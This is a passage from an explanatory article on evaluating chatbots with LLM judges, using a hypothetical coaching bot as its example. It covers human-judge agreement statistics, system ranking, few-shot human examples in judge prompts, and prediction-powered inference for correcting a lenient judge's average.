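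| How far apart people's scores were | What changed: GPT-4 | What changed: people | Why: GPT-4 | Why: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notes | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| All six the same | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| One point | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Two or more points | 0.15 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.57 |

GPT-4's overall agreement of 0.41 on "what changed" combines good agreement on the clearest notes with very little on the most disputed ones. On "why", GPT-4 seems almost as good as a person overall, but it is much worse on the notes where people were unanimous.

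The figures are 1.00 by definition because those groups contain only notes with identical scores. When He and colleagues left a person out before sorting the notes, the human figures fell to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why", but GPT-4 was still significantly worse.

GPT-4's apparent advantage on disputed explanations of why is also misleading. The usual comparison exaggerates it by setting GPT-4's alpha of 0.63 against the 0.40 between individual people. GPT-4 was compared with a median, and comparing people with a median too raises their alpha to 0.57. Sorting notes by disagreement also puts people at a disadvantage, because it selects notes on which their ratings happened to conflict. When one group of raters sorted the notes and another provided the comparison, GPT-4's lead was only 0.03.

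He and colleagues propose a single summary score, Human-Ceiling Agreement, which is 0 for random scoring and 1 for a judge that agrees with people as closely as they agree with each other. Items get more weight when people agree on them more closely. In their example, an item that three people score 5, 5 and 5 has a weight of 2, one scored 4, 4 and 3 has a weight of 0.67, and one scored 1, 3 and 5 has a weight of 0. A judge that gives both of the first two items a 4 gets 0.60 overall.

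This weighting is sensible when disagreement is mostly noise. It is less suitable for Coach Ray, because a reply that some students love and others hate would get no weight, even though the developer needs to know about it. The advice from He and colleagues is to report the groups separately and leave contested items to people. However, a developer can't tell which new conversations are contested until several people have rated them, so this advice is easier to follow in a test than in daily use.

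### Can a mediocre judge still rank systems?

If the developer only wants to know which chatbot is better, the judge doesn't have to be right about every conversation. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tested coding agents that solve programming problems by talking to a simulated user. Gemma 4 31B rated each agent's side of the conversation from 1 to 3 for coherence and naturalness. To check these ratings, people scored 360 conversations, 30 from each of 12 systems.

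For coherence, the weighted kappa between the judge and people was only 0.51, but the judge ranked 84.3% of pairs of systems in the same order as people did. For naturalness, kappa was 0.70 and the judge ranked every pair in the same order as people did.

These ranking figures cover only the pairs of systems that people rated significantly differently. Twelve systems form 66 pairs, of which 51 met this criterion for coherence and 42 for naturalness. Even among these pairs, the judge reversed 8 of the 51 coherence rankings. The results don't show how it would do on pairs that people rated more similarly.

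Some of the differences in naturalness were also obvious. GPT-5 often failed to end a conversation properly or repeated parts of its own instructions to the user, and Devstral never replied to the user in 23% to 34% of conversations. A developer choosing between two wordings of Coach Ray's prompt needs the judge to notice much smaller differences. To test whether it can, people should rate pairs of versions about as similar as those the judge will compare.

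### Showing the judge how people scored

When a judge uses the scale differently from people, one remedy is to include examples of human ratings in its prompt. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (Reani, Zhang and Tian, 2026) did this in a study of whether chatbots keep a sarcastic or cold persona over 100 turns. Five people rated 36 replies on seven-point scales and wrote a short reason for each rating. The replies covered every combination of three conditions (sarcastic, cold and no added persona), four subjects, and three stages of a conversation (early, middle and late).

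For each new reply, a program found three of the 36 rated examples that matched it on condition, subject and part of the conversation. The judge saw all five people's ratings and reasons for each example, including where they disagreed. Reani and colleagues then compared the judge's scores with people's average scores on a separate set of replies.

| Quality | Alpha between people | Judge's correlation with people | Judge's average error |
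|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Causing negative emotions | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.7 |
| Inappropriate communication | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.6 |
| Empathic language | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.4 |
| Seeming human | 0.59 | 0.54 | 2.0 |

The judge did well on everything except rating how human a reply seemed, which was also what people agreed on least. An average error of 2 points on a seven-point scale is too large for most purposes.

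Measuring how much the examples helped would require comparing these figures with the same judge's results without examples. Matching examples by persona may also have made the task too easy by showing the judge what kind of reply to expect. Suppose replies with no added persona averaged 5 for empathic language and the sarcastic and cold ones averaged 2, with a standard deviation of 0.7 within each group. A judge that gave every reply its group's average would then have a correlation of about 0.9 with human ratings. The correlation within each persona is therefore worth checking.

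Studies that compared prompts with and without examples have mixed results. Calderon and colleagues found that adding four human-labelled examples helped nearly all judges. On the news summaries, where people gave many top scores, the average share of human raters that GPT-4o-mini beat rose from 0 to 77%. The examples led the models to use the top of the scale more often, and their scores also followed people's more closely. But on emotional support for queer teenagers, the share that GPT-4o beat fell from 55% to 3%.

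Omar and colleagues found no overall benefit from including examples in the prompt with newer models. Judges passed in 35.3% of cases with examples and 37.3% without. With examples, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from passing on 65% of its datasets to 80%, while GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 41% to 29%. Examples are therefore worth trying, but the developer should compare prompts with and without them on conversations from which no examples were taken.

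### Correcting the average

Even if a judge is too lenient, a developer can use a small set of human ratings to correct its average. *Science* published this method, called prediction-powered inference, in 2023. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, a small human-rated sample gives an imprecise average, while a large set of judge ratings gives a biased one. The method combines the two:

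estimate = judge's average on unrated conversations + (people's average − judge's average on rated conversations)

Suppose a judge gives Coach Ray an average of 7.8 on 5,000 conversations that no person has rated. On another 200, the judge averages 7.6 and people average 6.9. The judge is 0.7 points too high on those 200, so the estimated human average for the 5,000 is 7.8 − 0.7 = 7.1.

People's average on the 200 was already an unbiased estimate, so the reason for using the judge is to make it more precise. The 200 conversations may happen to be slightly worse than usual, and the judge's scores on the other 5,000 can help correct for that. How much they help depends on how closely the judge follows people:

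error variance = variance of judge's scores / 5,000 + variance of (people's score − judge's score) / 200

If both sets of scores have a variance of 4 and their correlation is *r*, the difference between them has a variance of 4 + 4 − 8*r*. With a correlation of 0.7, that is 2.4, and the error variance is 4 / 5,000 + 2.4 / 200, or about 0.013. The 200 human ratings alone would give 4 / 200 = 0.020, so adding the judge's scores makes them about as informative as 310 human ratings would be on their own.

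With a correlation of 0.3, the error variance rises to about 0.029, which is higher than it would be without the judge. In this example, the correction reduces the error only if the correlation is above 0.52. GPT-4's correlation was above that for goal completion in SOTOPIA, but not for believability or knowledge.

The solution is to give a weak judge less weight, *w*:

estimate = people's average + *w* × (judge's average on unrated conversations − judge's average on rated conversations)

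A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. PPI++, a later version of the method, adjusts the weight to make the estimate more precise (*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, 2026). The table shows the best weights for the example.

| Correlation with people | Error variance, people only | Error variance, full weight | Best weight | Error variance, best weight |
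|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.013 | 0.67 | 0.011 |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 0.029 | 0.29 | 0.018 |

Collecting more human ratings would reduce the error variance much more than having the judge score more conversations. With a correlation of 0.7 and the best weight, even an unlimited number of judge-scored conversations would reduce it only from 0.0106 to 0.0102.

The method corrects the average score but leaves the errors in individual scores. A judge that rarely uses the ends of the scale will still miss the conversation in which Coach Ray went too far. To find such conversations, a developer has to improve the judge or have people read more conversations.

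The correction also assumes that the 200 conversations are a random sample of the ones the developer wants to score. If people rate only the conversations on which the judge is least certain, its average error on those may be quite different from its error on the rest. According to the ranking study, most versions of the method also require researchers to choose what to compare without looking at earlier preferences. Newer versions allow choices that depend on earlier results, but they need different formulas.

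Each system needs its own correction, because a judge can be more lenient with one than with another. In *SOTOPIA-π*, GPT-4's overestimate of Mistral-7B grew by more than a point during training, so a correction measured before training would have left the trained agent overrated by that much.

### Testing again

A replacement judge also needs testing, even if it is a stronger model. He et al. replaced the original judges with Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, and each agreed with people more closely than the original judges did in at most four of nine comparisons. On the programmers' notes, Claude Opus 4.8 was better than GPT-4 at judging what had changed (0.54 versus 0.41) but worse at judging why (0.60 versus 0.75).

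A developer who has kept the conversations and each person's ratings can test a new judge just by having it score the same conversations. Testing a judge on a new version of Coach Ray or a new group of users requires new conversations and new human ratings.
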